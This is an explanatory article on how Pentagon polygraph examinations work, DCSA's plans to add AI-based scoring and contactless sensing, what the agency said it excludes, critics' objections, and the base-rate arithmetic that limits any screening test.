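# Has the Pentagon given up on AI analysis of polygraph tests?

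## How polygraph tests work and who runs them at the Pentagon

Pentagon officials say their current overhaul of polygraph testing does not include some kinds of artificial intelligence, as Sternstein reported in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026). It is unclear which kinds it still includes.

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, while the person answers yes-or-no questions. John Larson, a police officer in Berkeley, California, invented the modern version a little over a century ago, according to Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers*. The US federal government has used polygraphs since 1951. The popular name, lie detector, is misleading because the instrument measures bodily arousal, from which an examiner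 infers whether the person lied. That inference depends on which questions the examiner asks and how the examiner compares the reactions to them.

### The examination from start to finish

A polygraph examination begins with a pretest interview, which may last from 30 minutes to two hours or longer, according to the National Research Council's scientific review, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The Department of Defense's *Polygraph and Credibility Assessment (PCA) Procedures* (2010) requires the examiner to obtain consent, in writing except in a few intelligence and foreign-screening cases. The examiner must also explain how the instrument works, disclose whether anyone is watching or recording, and tell the person that they may stop at any time. The two then go through every question on the test, so that none comes as a surprise.

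The examiner also uses the interview to persuade the person that the polygraph works. In a "stimulation test", the examiner asks the person to pick a playing card, or a number between three and seven, and then to deny having picked each card or number in turn while connected to the instrument. The examiner then points to the reaction that revealed the lie. The National Research Council noted that these demonstrations sometimes involve deceiving the examinee. Examiners hope that someone who believes in the instrument will fear it only if they have something to hide.

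For the test itself, the examiner attaches sensors, including a blood-pressure cuff on the arm and electrodes on the fingers. In *DCSA polygraph, a step closer to a more trusted workforce*, Bassett (2025) described being a practice subject for student examiners and feeling a heartbeat in the arm under the cuff. Pentagon examiners must also use a movement sensor, because some people try to distort the record, for instance by moving at chosen moments. The examiner reads out around a dozen questions with pauses between them, and usually repeats the series at least once. The record is still called a chart because pens once drew it on a moving strip of paper.

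Questions about the matter under investigation, such as "Did you rob the bank on Friday?", are called relevant questions. A reaction to one of these means nothing by itself, since some people react strongly to everything and others hardly at all, so examiners compare it with the same person's reaction to another question. In the oldest format, the other question is neutral, such as whether today is Monday. Most later formats use comparison questions, which are meant to trouble even an honest person. An examiner might steer the person towards answering no to "Have you ever stolen anything?", expecting that answer to be untrue. In a directed-lie test, the examiner tells the person to answer the comparison question falsely. The Pentagon's polygraph institute developed a directed-lie test for security screening, the Test of Espionage and Sabotage.

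According to this theory, a truthful person will react at least as strongly to the comparison questions as to the relevant ones, while a deceptive person will react more strongly to the relevant ones.

To turn that comparison into numbers, the scorer rates each bodily measure on a seven-point scale for each relevant question. On the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, the scorer adds up the ratings across all the charts and checks the total against preset thresholds. Examiners who use the neutral-question format typically form an impression from the chart as a whole instead. The National Research Council judged that format unsuitable for scientific evaluation because the procedure can vary so much between examiners.

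In a test about a specific allegation, the Department of Defense allows its examiners only three verdicts: "deception indicated", "no deception indicated" and "no opinion". In a screening test, the first two become "significant response" and "no significant response", which are more cautious terms for the same kind of reading. A verdict becomes official only after a quality-control reviewer has examined the data.

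If any question remains unresolved, the examiner holds a post-test interview immediately. The examiner may say that the person seems to be having a problem with a particular topic and ask what might explain it. If the person misunderstood the question, the examiner can clarify it and run the test again. Often the person volunteers information. Pentagon examinations in 2010–11 produced 3,903 admissions of misconduct, or about nine per hundred examinations, according to an internal study described by the Federation of American Scientists. The admissions ranged from minor security violations to serious crimes. Some people confess before the test starts. Thomas Mauriello, a former Defense Department agent who has conducted about 1,200 examinations, told the US public broadcaster NPR, in an article republished by Michigan Public, that more people had confessed before the sensors went on.

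Security officials value the polygraph mainly for the admissions it produces, many of which have later proved true. But these admissions are poor evidence that the charts reveal lies. The National Research Council pointed out that an examination can lead people to confess if they believe the instrument will catch them, whether or not it would. In principle, a box with no working parts could also produce confessions. Counting admissions is likewise no way to establish that an AI program reads charts correctly, since people might have confessed anyway.

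### Why a strong reaction counts as a sign of deception

The psychologist William Marston reported in 1917 that blood pressure rose when people lied, and he attributed the rise to fear. A later explanation is that the wish to deny conflicts with a lifelong habit of answering straightforwardly, and this conflict produces a larger bodily reaction than either would alone. Another is that a question about a crime revives some of the emotion the guilty person felt while committing it. Researchers had not tested any of these ideas in detail on polygraph examinations when the National Research Council reviewed them.

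Whichever explanation is right, a polygraph can detect lying only if lying causes a state of mind that truthful answering does not. That state must also change the body in ways the sensors can pick up, and the scoring must distinguish those changes from changes with other causes.

Stress, fear, guilt, anger, excitement and worry about being disbelieved can all produce the reactions that a polygraph records. If an employee who has never leaked anything knows that their career may depend on the result, a question about leaking secrets could easily alarm them more than one about a petty theft years ago. Their chart would then resemble a liar's. The examiner's manner can also affect these reactions. The National Research Council compared the problem to "white-coat hypertension", in which a patient's blood pressure rises because a doctor is measuring it.

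The test can also miss someone who is lying. If it works mainly through fear of detection, a trained spy who knows its limits and is not afraid of it may pass.

Comparison questions are supposed to account for general nervousness, since a nervous person should be nervous throughout the test. *Your Polygraph Examination* (2025), a card that the National Security Agency gives to job applicants, tells them that nervousness is "expected and accounted for". But a person can be calm about the comparison questions and frightened of one particular accusation, and comparing the responses will not reveal why they differ. Specialists still disagree about how well the technique works. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) recounts that proponents put its accuracy at 90 percent or better, while the 2003 review found a weak scientific basis and an unknown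 error rate.

Better software might measure a reaction more precisely, or score it more consistently than a tired examiner would. But it cannot determine whether fear or deception caused the reaction if both produce the same data.

### Screening and specific-incident examinations

The Pentagon uses the polygraph for two purposes. A specific-incident examination concerns one known event or allegation, such as a theft or a leak. A screening examination is for employees and applicants who are not suspected of any particular act.

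For a criminal investigation, the Department of Defense permits a specific-incident polygraph examination only if the offense is punishable by at least a year's confinement. Investigators must also have already interviewed the person, have reason to believe that the person was involved in the offense or knows something about it, and have investigated as far as circumstances permit by other means. Investigators in recent leak inquiries have used the polygraph similarly, to question members of the Joint Staff about disclosures of munitions shortages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon issues polygraph tests in hunt for leakers of munition shortages*.

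Polygraph screening tests cover set topics. The counterintelligence-scope examination covers espionage, terrorism, sabotage (including planting malware on government computers), mishandling of classified information and unauthorized foreign contacts. An expanded version adds falsified security forms, serious crime and illegal drugs. NSA applicants answer questions on all of these topics, and their tests take two to four hours on average.

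A screening test has no known event to ask about, so its questions have to be general, such as "Have you released classified information to any unauthorized person?" Such a question can lead honest people to search their memories and wonder whether, for example, a remark at dinner counts. It also resembles a comparison question. Some analysts have argued that this makes screening harder, because the method depends on people reacting differently to the two kinds of question. Screening applicants also requires the assumption that someone who lies about past misconduct is at risk of committing some other kind of misconduct later.

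General questions also rule out the concealed information test, in which the examiner asks about details that only investigators and people present at the event would know. In a burglary case, the examiner might list five possible points of entry, one of them real. Someone who denies all knowledge but keeps reacting to the true details probably knows about the burglary. An examiner asking whether any espionage has ever taken place has no such details to use.

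The National Research Council warned against applying accuracy figures from examinations about specific events to screening examinations, or vice versa. Most of the research it reviewed concerned specific events, but most Pentagon examinations are for screening.

### DCSA, NCCA and the number of tests

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people who hold or apply for security clearances, is running the overhaul, which it calls "Modernizing Polygraph". The agency includes the National Center for Credibility Assessment (NCCA), at Fort Jackson, South Carolina. "Credibility assessment" is the Pentagon's term for all methods of judging truthfulness. FAS's *DoD Adds "Credibility Assessment" to Polygraph Program* traces the term to a 2007 directive. The current definition, in the Department of Defense's *Credibility Assessment (CA) Program* (2015), covers "behavioral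 measures" as well as bodily reactions, so it allows for much more than the polygraph.

Bassett reported that NCCA trains every federal polygraph examiner, in a course of about 12 weeks, and oversees 30 federal polygraph programs. Its inspectors check that those programs follow law and policy. According to DCSA's *The National Center for Credibility Assessment (NCCA)*, the center also studies countermeasures, helps test new tools, and advises the Director of National Intelligence on standards. A method that NCCA adopts can therefore spread well beyond the Pentagon.

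The center used to belong to the Defense Intelligence Agency. DCSA (2021) announced that it had taken over operational control on October 1, 2021, and Leishman (2021) reported the change three days later in *DCSA Takes Operational Control of Credibility Assessment Service Center*. The 2021 date is more likely than the 2020 date on a historical DCSA page, because DCSA announced the change at the time and a Pentagon directive revised in October 2020 still placed the center under the Defense Intelligence Agency.

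Most of the testing happens outside the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). The Department of Defense lists the organizations that may conduct polygraph examinations: Army, Navy and Air Force investigators, Army intelligence, the inspector general's criminal investigators, and four intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The list doesn't name DCSA, but the under secretary of defense for intelligence and security can approve other organizations.

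The department's examiners carried out 43,434 polygraph examinations in 2011, including 10,824 at the NSA and 8,404 at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites. FAS calculated that, excluding those two agencies, the total rose from 11,566 about a decade earlier to 24,206 in 2011. These figures are public only because a reporter obtained the internal study, and no later total for the whole department appears to be public.

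Under the Department of Defense rules, as revised in 2020, the polygraph is the only instrument that may be used to screen "U.S. persons", a group that includes American citizens. Research and testing are exempt, so the department can study other tools before they are approved. Before a new tool goes into use, NCCA must confirm that independent research and field tests support its accuracy, and the under secretary must approve it.

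### Where AI could enter

Computers could already interpret polygraph charts in 2003, though some developers refused to show the National Research Council how their scoring programs worked. The Pentagon also has an approved instrument, the Preliminary Credibility Assessment Screening System, which uses an algorithm to evaluate skin and blood-vessel reactions. Operators may use it only on people who are not U.S. persons. The sensors could also change. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, has backed one prototype that uses ordinary consumer cameras and another that draws on research devices for monitoring bodily signals, according to the trade outlet Potomac Officers Club. A camera aimed at a face may therefore be measuring bodily functions rather than expressions.

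Facial action coding, a separate technique, records which facial muscles move, and some analysts infer emotion from the pattern. Vocal analysis is used to try to detect stress or deception from the sound of a voice, such as a tremor. DCSA says its current research includes neither. Analysis of words uses what a person said or wrote, so a program could do it from a transcript alone.

Eye tracking, or oculomotor deception detection, measures pupil size and eye movements while a person reads and answers questions on a screen. Biometric Update's *Eye movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization* reports that DCSA has been evaluating commercial systems of this kind, and that NCCA commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to write a decision algorithm the government would own.

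Software could also ask the questions. *A Field Assessment of Automated Presentations of Polygraph Test* (Krapohl, Dutton and Pruett, 2022) examined this approach. Playing a fixed list of questions in the same voice every time requires no AI, but a program that conducted the pretest interview, or pressed someone about a reaction afterwards, would need to hold a conversation.

Most of the other jobs call for a classifier, which is a program that sorts cases into groups. To build one for polygraph charts, engineers would collect charts from people whose truthfulness they knew from independent evidence. They would reduce each chart to a few numbers, such as how much more the skin reacted to the relevant questions than to the comparison questions. In a simple classifier the program multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

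score = (weight 1 × skin difference) + (weight 2 × breathing difference) + (weight 3 × blood-pressure difference)

During training, the computer adjusts the weights so that deceptive people get high scores and truthful people get low ones as often as possible. The program then scores new charts, and someone has to decide how high a score must be to flag a person. More elaborate classifiers can learn from the raw recording, but they also produce a score or a label, so neither kind needs to be able to generate text.

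A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write and converse. It is a form of generative AI, which means programs that create new content, including pictures and voices. A language model can also do a classifier's job, as when someone pastes a transcript into a chatbot and asks whether the speaker seems to be lying. But a classifier does not have to be a language model, even when it works on words.

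DCSA told reporters that its polygraph research uses neither generative AI nor large language models. A program can score a polygraph chart or a record of eye movements without using either.

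## What the Pentagon said and what its papers show

On September 30, 2026, DCSA told Defense News by email that its current polygraph research does not involve generative AI, large language models, or the analysis of facial expressions and voices. Five days earlier, news outlets had reported that the agency wanted $30.3 million for a lie detector with AI scoring. The statement and the reports can both be true, because DCSA did not rule out software that scores breathing and pulse.

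### From the July slides to the October article

Sternstein's October article, which prompted the question of whether the Pentagon had given up, drew on declassified presentation slides and earlier Defense Department statements. Sternstein reported from these that as of July 2026 the Pentagon had been "prepping" AI tools that analyze text, voices and faces to estimate trustworthiness. According to the slides, researchers had also been developing models to scan spoken and written language for patterns of "deceptive speech". It is hard to tell how far the work had gone, because "prepping" could describe an early laboratory study or a tool nearly ready for examiners.

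DCSA had already defended one AI tool in public. In May 2025, Sternstein wrote about AI voice agents, which question people aloud. Pentagon officials said these agents could now guide interrogations worldwide, according to the summary on Defense News' *Author Aliya Sternstein* page. DCSA spokesperson Royal Reff said the agency had developed its own voice agent to reduce the gender and cultural biases of human interviewers. The remark appears in FIE UNDEF's *Cómo los robots de voz de IA amenazan la psiquis*, an Argentine university's repost of the article.

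The polygraph was in the news in early September 2026 because investigators had tested roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff to find out who had talked to journalists (Loving, 2026, *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*). The tests followed news coverage of how far the war with Iran had depleted US weapons stockpiles, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in MIT Technology Review. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon has increasingly used polygraphs to trace leaks.

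That article, by Amit Katwala, appeared in MIT Technology Review on September 25. It described a budget request for a program called "Polygraph+" or "Polygraph Next", which the trade publication Inside Defense had reported first. DCSA did not respond when the magazine asked for details.

The agency replied by email on September 30 after Defense News asked it about criticisms from national security lawyers, scientists and AI auditors. Sternstein's article appeared on October 5 in Defense News, Military Times and their sister titles. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of loyalty?* (Sternstein, 2026), a version on the sister site C4ISRNet last modified on October 7, quotes the same email but replaces "trustworthiness" with "loyalty" in the headline. A polygraph examiner asks whether a person did particular things, whereas loyalty and trustworthiness are judgments about character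 and what the person might do later.

### What DCSA ruled out

DCSA wrote that "active research and development" for Modernizing Polygraph "does not incorporate generative super intelligence, also known as artificial intelligence". "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI, which the White House used in the title of a presidential action that September. DCSA excluded generative AI, not AI in general, and went on to exclude several other technologies.

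| Technology | DCSA's position | Example of its use in a polygraph examination |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Not in current research | A program that writes questions or speaks them in an artificial voice |
| Large language models | Not in current research | A chatbot that interviews a person or judges a transcript |
| Facial action coding | Not in current research | Software that infers emotion from the movement of facial muscles |
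| Micro-expression analysis | Not in current research | Software that looks for expressions lasting a fraction of a second |
| Vocal analyses | Not in current research | Software that infers stress from the sound of a voice |
| Other models for finding "deceptive speech" | Not addressed, according to Sternstein | A classifier that sorts transcripts by their choice of words |
| Algorithms that score bodily signals | Not among the exclusions | A classifier that combines breathing, pulse and sweat readings |
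| Sensors that work without contact | Not among the exclusions | A camera that measures heart rate |
| Eye tracking | Not among the exclusions | A camera that records pupil size while a person reads questions |

If the email is accurate, the polygraph overhaul does not include the voice and face tools that most troubled the critics. It also does not include chatbots, whether to question the person or to assess the answers.

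But DCSA was describing only one program. The exclusions do not cover research that another Pentagon office funds or that DCSA runs under another heading. Such work can easily change headings. DCSA first funded its eye-tracking research under a budget line called "Insider Threat". By 2025, Biometric Update reported, the agency had moved nearly $8 million, most of the program's funding, into the account for a data system that monitors people who already hold positions of trust. A search for only projects with "polygraph" in the name would have missed the eye-tracking research.

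DCSA also did not say in its email whether it had canceled the tools for voices and faces, moved them to another program, or never counted them as part of Modernizing Polygraph. It added that the department would "continue to monitor emerging scientific capabilities" and consider whether they might be useful later. That leaves the department free to take up the excluded technologies again.

An email to a reporter doesn't bind DCSA, which could change its research plans without telling anyone. The department's rule that only the polygraph may be used to screen US persons is a firmer restriction, but it exempts research and testing.

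The largest gap in DCSA's exclusions concerns language. The exclusion of large language models would cover a program that used a chatbot to judge transcripts. But a simpler program might count how often a person uses certain words, or measure how much detail an answer contains, and feed those figures to a classifier. None of the exclusions covers that, unless "vocal analyses" includes word choice as well as the sound of the voice.

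Some language models fall between these two cases. Engineers can use a model just to turn text into a list of numbers, which a separate classifier then sorts. In Sternstein's account of the email, large language models are chatbots and other programs trained on giant data sets to converse. It is unclear whether DCSA would count a model that never converses as a large language model. To settle this, the agency would have to say whether any software in the program takes a person's words as input.

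There is a similar uncertainty about faces, because ruling out facial action coding and micro-expression analysis does not necessarily rule out every use of facial movement. In both methods, people or software identify movements or expressions and then interpret them. A classifier trained directly on video could learn to use facial movements without anyone having named or coded them. There is no public evidence that DCSA is building such a classifier.

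### The $30.3 million request

The request appears in DCSA's research and development budget for fiscal 2027. According to *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026), the agency wants $6.42 million in 2027 and between $5.65 million and $6.45 million in each year from 2028 to 2031. The later amounts total about $23.9 million. Such steady sums suggest continuing development more than a large purchase of new instruments.

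Congress had not approved the request when the reports appeared on September 25, and fiscal 2027 began on October 1. Congress normally votes on this money one year at a time, so the figures for later years are plans. Congress can also give an agency more than it wants. For fiscal 2023, Congress added $3 million for eye-tracking deception detection, and a DCSA spokesperson told Biometric Update that the agency's work on such systems was "in response to a congressional requirement".

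DCSA says Polygraph Next is meant to "modernize federal polygraph and credibility assessment technologies" and make them more accurate and reliable. Its plans include "standoff sensing", scoring by AI and machine learning, automated scoring, and decision aids. It also wants cloud storage and data-analysis tools to refine the software. The agency would use the results to vet staff, including prospective employees, and for "insider threat detection", or looking for people who might misuse the access they already have.

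#### Reading the body without attached sensors

The Pentagon has spent several years developing standoff sensing, which means taking bodily readings without attaching anything to the person. In 2023, the Defense Innovation Unit selected Presage Technologies and Altec Research for its two prototypes. Presage says its camera system can detect a person's pulse and breathing rate, Stanciuc reported, while Altec's device tracks head movement, facial skin temperature and pore activity.

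Four universities were to evaluate the prototypes: Carnegie Mellon, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Maryland and Columbia. According to Potomac Officers Club's *DIU Developing Enhanced Credibility Assessment Tool*, they would check whether the prototypes met health-care industry standards, the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and its requirements for putting new systems into service. Meeting a health-care standard for measuring pulse would show that a camera measures pulse correctly, but a separate test would still be needed to determine whether the pulse reveals a lie.

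Contactless sensors could also allow testing without a person's knowledge, since someone who isn't wearing a blood-pressure cuff might not realize that a camera in the room is recording their pulse. Current Pentagon rules require consent to a polygraph examination, and none of the reports on the request describes a plan for covert testing. Still, the combination of standoff sensing and insider-threat detection makes it important to know whether DCSA would use the sensors only in formal examinations.

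#### Letting software score the test

Automated scoring does not always involve AI. A program could apply the same fixed rules as a human scorer, whereas a classifier learns its weights from examples. A decision aid shows the results to an examiner, who still decides what to do with them.

The Defense Innovation Unit had sought something more ambitious when it invited companies to propose prototypes. DefenseScoop's *Defense Department moving to automate polygraph processes* quotes its call for automated scoring "in lieu of" scoring by humans. The unit complained that trained evaluators had to prepare, gather and analyze polygraph data by hand while the Pentagon faced a backlog of security clearances. It wanted a system to outperform current methods and reduce human error and bias.

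The signals on its list were breathing, heart rate, blood pressure, the skin's electrical activity, pupil size and eye movements. It also wanted models that could discover new measures of credibility. Such a model would search the recordings for any pattern that separated truthful from deceptive people, even if nobody could explain why it would be related to lying. The model might find a real sign of deception that examiners had missed, or it might find a quirk of the training data, such as a difference in lighting between two groups of volunteers.

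The invitation also asked for natural language processing, software that handles speech or text. So the polygraph program was already connected to language analysis by 2023, well before the slides Sternstein described. News reports do not list language analysis among the technologies in the 2027 request. DCSA may have dropped it or may be paying for it elsewhere.

The contractors and the unit would work in three phases: comparing existing scoring and sensing technologies, testing and improving the prototypes in a laboratory, and getting approval to run them on Pentagon networks. As DefenseScoop describes them, none of these phases includes a trial on real polygraph examinations. Before the department could adopt a new tool, NCCA would still have to find support for it in independent research and field tests. If a prototype succeeded, however, the Pentagon could give its maker a much larger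 production contract without another competition.

#### Several names for overlapping work

The spending is hard to track because officials have used several names. The Defense Innovation Unit called its project Polygraph+, and DCSA's budget request uses both that name and Polygraph Next. In its email to Defense News, DCSA called its effort Modernizing Polygraph. HigherGov's *General Support to OUSD(Intelligence and Security)*, a commercial summary of budget papers, describes another initiative, Reimagining Polygraph, in the fiscal 2026 budget of the Office of the Secretary of Defense. That initiative is meant to identify, develop and improve technologies for credibility assessment and bring them into Pentagon operations.

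The shared name suggests that DCSA's request continues the Defense Innovation Unit's project. NCCA and the office of the under secretary for intelligence and security both took part in that project. The under secretary's office is also responsible for Reimagining Polygraph. But these links do not prove that all four names refer to one program.

The budget for Reimagining Polygraph is also unclear. The department requested about $3.5 million for 2026 for the budget line that contains it, which also funds work on surveillance, physical security and the release of information to foreign partners. Even the full amount would be only a little more than half of what DCSA wants for Polygraph Next in 2027.

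### Whether the request contradicts the statement

None of the technologies reported in the budget request is on DCSA's list of exclusions.

| Item in the budget request | Did DCSA exclude it? | Where the two could still conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Standoff sensing | No | If the cameras also read facial expressions |
| AI and machine-learning scoring | No | If the scoring program relies on a large language model or on the sound of a voice |
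| Automated scoring | No | Only if it uses one of the excluded methods |
| Decision aids | No | If they use generative AI to write assessments for the examiner |
| Cloud storage and data analysis | No | If the analysis uses an excluded technology |
| Vetting and insider-threat detection | No; the exclusions concern technologies, not uses | None |

The request and the email therefore do not contradict each other. Polygraph Next and Modernizing Polygraph are probably the same program, since DCSA was describing a polygraph modernization effort in both cases. If so, DCSA wants to develop AI that scores bodily signals, without using generative AI or analyzing voices and facial expressions. If they are different programs, the exclusions do not apply to Polygraph Next. In either case, DCSA has asked for money to develop AI for lie detection.

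The slides are harder to reconcile with the email. According to Sternstein, the Pentagon was preparing tools for voices and faces in July. Less than three months later, DCSA said such tools had no part in its current polygraph research. If the slides described work that was part of Modernizing Polygraph, DCSA must have dropped or reclassified it; otherwise, nothing need have changed. Only a fuller account of which office ran the research, and under which budget, could settle this.

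### What the critics object to

According to Sternstein, the critics Defense News consulted mainly argued that using AI to scan speech patterns, vocal stress or facial expressions lacks scientific backing, will compound errors, and may violate civil liberties in a field where people already have few of them.

Part of the scientific objection is that a program can spot false statements without detecting deception, which Sternstein defines as lying knowingly and willfully. An applicant who gives the wrong date for a foreign trip may have forgotten the right one. To detect deception, the program would need some sign of what the applicant knew and intended.

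Errors can compound when engineers train a program on the results of another fallible test. If they used examiners' past verdicts as the correct answers, the program would learn to reproduce the examiners' mistakes, and could seem highly accurate because its results matched theirs. More cloud storage would not solve this problem, since a million recordings are of little help if nobody knows which people were lying.

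The civil liberties worry is that a doubtful reading could affect someone's job or clearance when they have little chance to challenge it. Software could make a challenge even harder if neither the examiner nor the employee could tell why it produced a particular score.

The academics MIT Technology Review interviewed raised related doubts about the budget request. Kyri Kotsoglou, a law professor at Northumbria University in the UK, thought the project was misguided because it tries to reduce something complex to something tangible. Sophie van der Zee of Erasmus University in Rotterdam said people who know how such a system works can beat it, *Media Monitor* reported. A second digest, also called *Media Monitor* (2026), quotes the magazine as saying that experts see AI lie detection as "the worst of both worlds".

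Marion Oswald, a law professor, feared that officials would use the new tools more as a psychological prop than as a scientific instrument. This is plausible because the existing polygraph already depends heavily on people believing in it. An examiner who said that an AI had found a problem might get more admissions, even if the AI's score was poor. Oswald also linked the project to the current administration's worries about leaks and disloyalty. Those worries may explain some of the present interest in the polygraph, but not the project's origin, because the Defense Innovation Unit chose its companies in 2023, under the previous administration.

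In its email, DCSA answered only some of these objections. By saying that it is not working on analysis of voices and facial expressions, the agency avoided having to defend it. But the academics' doubts about a new lie detector apply equally to a program that reads pulse and sweat, and DCSA has not denied working on one.

### AI in the rest of DCSA's vetting work

DCSA is open about using AI in other parts of its work. In June 2026 Mark Nehmer, an analytics and innovation chief at the agency, said AI could cut parts of the vetting process from "months to hours". Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* reports that Nehmer described having AI make many very small decisions and then give a human analyst a package of evidence, so the analyst could check whether it supported the conclusion.

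A recent overhaul of military purchasing encourages officials to buy from commercial suppliers, and Nehmer expected it to bring DCSA about 43,000 clearance requests a year. Nehmer did not say which AI systems the agency would use. They could include large language models without contradicting the September email, which was only about polygraph research.

DCSA is also applying AI to insider threats. At an earlier webinar, James Shappell, who directs the agency's Insider Threat Management and Analysis Center, described a central system that would combine the agency's large data holdings so that authorized staff could assess worrying behavior. According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, the agency is matching those data to existing guides for assessing the risk of workplace violence and terrorist radicalization. Trained assessors use such guides to consider a set list of factors before making their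 own judgment. Shappell said the agency did not want to "lose the human in the loop", and that AI is only as good as the people who train and implement it.

Both officials were describing software that sorts information for a person to review. Much of that information is easier to check than a polygraph score. If the software flags a clearance holder's arrest, an analyst can check that the arrest record concerns the right person, but there may be no record to confirm that someone's pulse indicates deception. Predictions about who will become violent or betray secrets are also hard to verify, so the insider-threat work shares some of the polygraph's difficulties.

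Simple automation has already greatly changed background checks. DCSA used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five or ten years, but now continuously searches databases for new information about them. Heather Green, then a senior DCSA vetting official, said in 2024 that if police arrested someone on a Friday, an analyst would see it on Monday morning. Mark Livingston, then the agency's acting deputy director, said that DCSA now found potentially damaging information about holders of secret clearances seven years and one month sooner than under the old system, and about holders of top-secret clearances two years and seven months sooner.

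Green added that DCSA would eventually use a "biometric-based data source" in this monitoring. Green was talking about a source of criminal records, so "biometric" may mean only that the system would match people by their fingerprints. Biometric Update instead treated the remark as a public link between continuous vetting and the eye-tracking research.

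## What the arithmetic of screening implies

Very few of the people who take the Pentagon's screening tests are likely to be spies. This limits how strongly a failed test can indicate that someone is a spy, whether an examiner, a fixed formula or an AI program scores it.

A test's accuracy has two parts, sensitivity (the share of deceptive people it flags) and specificity (the share of truthful people it clears). The meaning of a result also depends on the base rate, the share of people tested who have done what the test is meant to detect. Researchers can estimate sensitivity and specificity in a laboratory, but the base rate depends on who takes the test.

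### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. Suppose they all take a test with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 84 percent. The test flags 8 of the 10 spies. It also flags 16 percent of the 9,990 innocent employees, or about 1,598 false positives. Of the about 1,606 people who fail, only about one in 200 is a spy.

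When the same test is given to criminal suspects, those who fail are much more likely to be guilty. If half of 10,000 suspects are guilty, it flags 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones, so 83 percent of those who fail are guilty. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but the employees include 999 innocent people for every spy, so even a modest error rate flags far more innocent people than spies.

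The general formula is:

chance that a flagged person is guilty = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

For the employees, that is (0.80 × 0.001) ÷ [(0.80 × 0.001) + (0.16 × 0.999)], or about 0.5 percent.

Leak investigations usually fall somewhere between these two cases. If five of the roughly 50 Joint Staff members investigators tested had leaked, the test in the example would flag four leakers and about seven innocent people. If only one had leaked, a person who failed would have about a one-in-eleven chance of being the leaker, which is far better than one in 200 but still a weak basis for an accusation.

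Nobody knows how many spies are in the security agencies. The National Research Council reasoned that even if there were ten times as many major threats as press reports suggest, the base rate would almost certainly be far below 1 percent. The base rate is probably much higher for lesser breaches, such as telling a spouse about classified work. A program that looks for those breaches will have more correct results, though it may be no better at finding spies.

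### Moving the threshold

One way to reduce false positives is to demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone. The Council calculated how this would change the results for the 10,000 employees.

| Share of spies the test is set to catch | Spies flagged | Innocent employees flagged | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| 50 percent | 5 | 340 | 5 |
| 20 percent | 2 | 39 | 8 |

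At the strictest setting, only 41 people fail, few enough to investigate, but eight of the ten spies pass. The test still classifies 99.5 percent of the employees correctly, but an official who passed everyone without testing them would classify 99.9 percent correctly. The percentage of correct answers alone is therefore almost useless for judging a screening tool, including one that uses AI.

The Pentagon's results suggest that it has used a fairly strict threshold. It reported in 2001 that 290 people, about 3 percent, reacted significantly or disclosed something of substance in 8,784 counterintelligence-scope examinations. In the Council's example, the test flags about that share of employees when set to catch half the spies. Real polygraph tests are probably less accurate than the one in the example, and some of the 290 may have been counted only because of what they disclosed. The Council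 concluded that most major security threats who took the Pentagon's test would pass it. It also thought that Robert Hanssen, who spied from inside the FBI for 15 years, would probably have escaped detection for much of that time even if he had taken three polygraph tests.

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a spy than to flag an innocent person. If it is 1,000 times worse, and there are 999 innocent employees for every spy, it makes sense to flag anyone whose chart looks more like a spy's than an innocent person's. If it is only 100 times worse, a chart should be about ten times as typical of spies as of innocent people before anyone is flagged. The Council doubted that anyone could put a missed spy, a ruined career and low morale on one numerical scale, so it left this judgment to policymakers. It also found that officials showed little awareness of making such a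 choice.

Examiners can also differ in how readily they judge a chart to show guilt. In an experiment by Szucko and Kleinmuntz (1981), which the National Research Council described, six experienced interpreters rated 30 charts for signs of guilt. If the same cutoff had been applied to all their ratings, one interpreter would have flagged 27 percent of the innocent people and another 76 percent. Software could remove much of this variation by applying the same rule to every chart. That would be fairer and would let officials see which trade-off they had chosen, but they would still have to choose between flagging more innocent people and missing more guilty ones.

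### How accurate a screening test would need to be

The Council's example assumes a test more accurate than the polygraph, with an "accuracy index" of 0.90. If such a test scored one deceptive and one truthful person chosen at random, it would rate the deceptive person as more likely to be lying nine times in ten. A coin toss would have an index of 0.50. The median in the laboratory studies the Council reviewed was 0.86, and the Council expected lower accuracy in real examinations, especially in screening.

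Lower accuracy greatly increases the number of false positives. If the index fell to 0.80 and the test still had to catch 8 of the 10 spies, it would flag at least 3,616 innocent employees. At 0.70 it would flag at least 5,072, more than half of the workforce. (The same set of calculations gives 1,664 for an index of 0.90, slightly more than the 1,598 in the main example, a gap that rounding could explain.)

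Now suppose officials wanted half of those who failed the test to be actual spies. A test that caught 8 spies could flag only 8 of the 9,990 innocent employees, or 0.08 percent. Its specificity would have to be about 99.92 percent, and its false positive rate would have to fall from 16 percent to a two-hundredth of that.

Even the polygraph's supporters do not report such accuracy. According to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007), a report for Congress, the American Polygraph Association cited 80 research projects with accuracy between 80 and 98 percent. Most of them concerned specific events, but the association argued that screening should be about as accurate because it uses the same bodily measures and may rely on the same psychology. If sensitivity and specificity were both 98 percent, the test would flag an average of 9.8 spies and about 200 innocent employees.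 That would be a great improvement, but about 95 percent of the people who failed would still be innocent.

It would also be hard to prove that a tool had reached 99.92 percent. To be 95 percent confident of it, researchers would have to test about 3,750 truthful people without flagging any of them. A trial with 100 volunteers would be far too small, however well the software performed.

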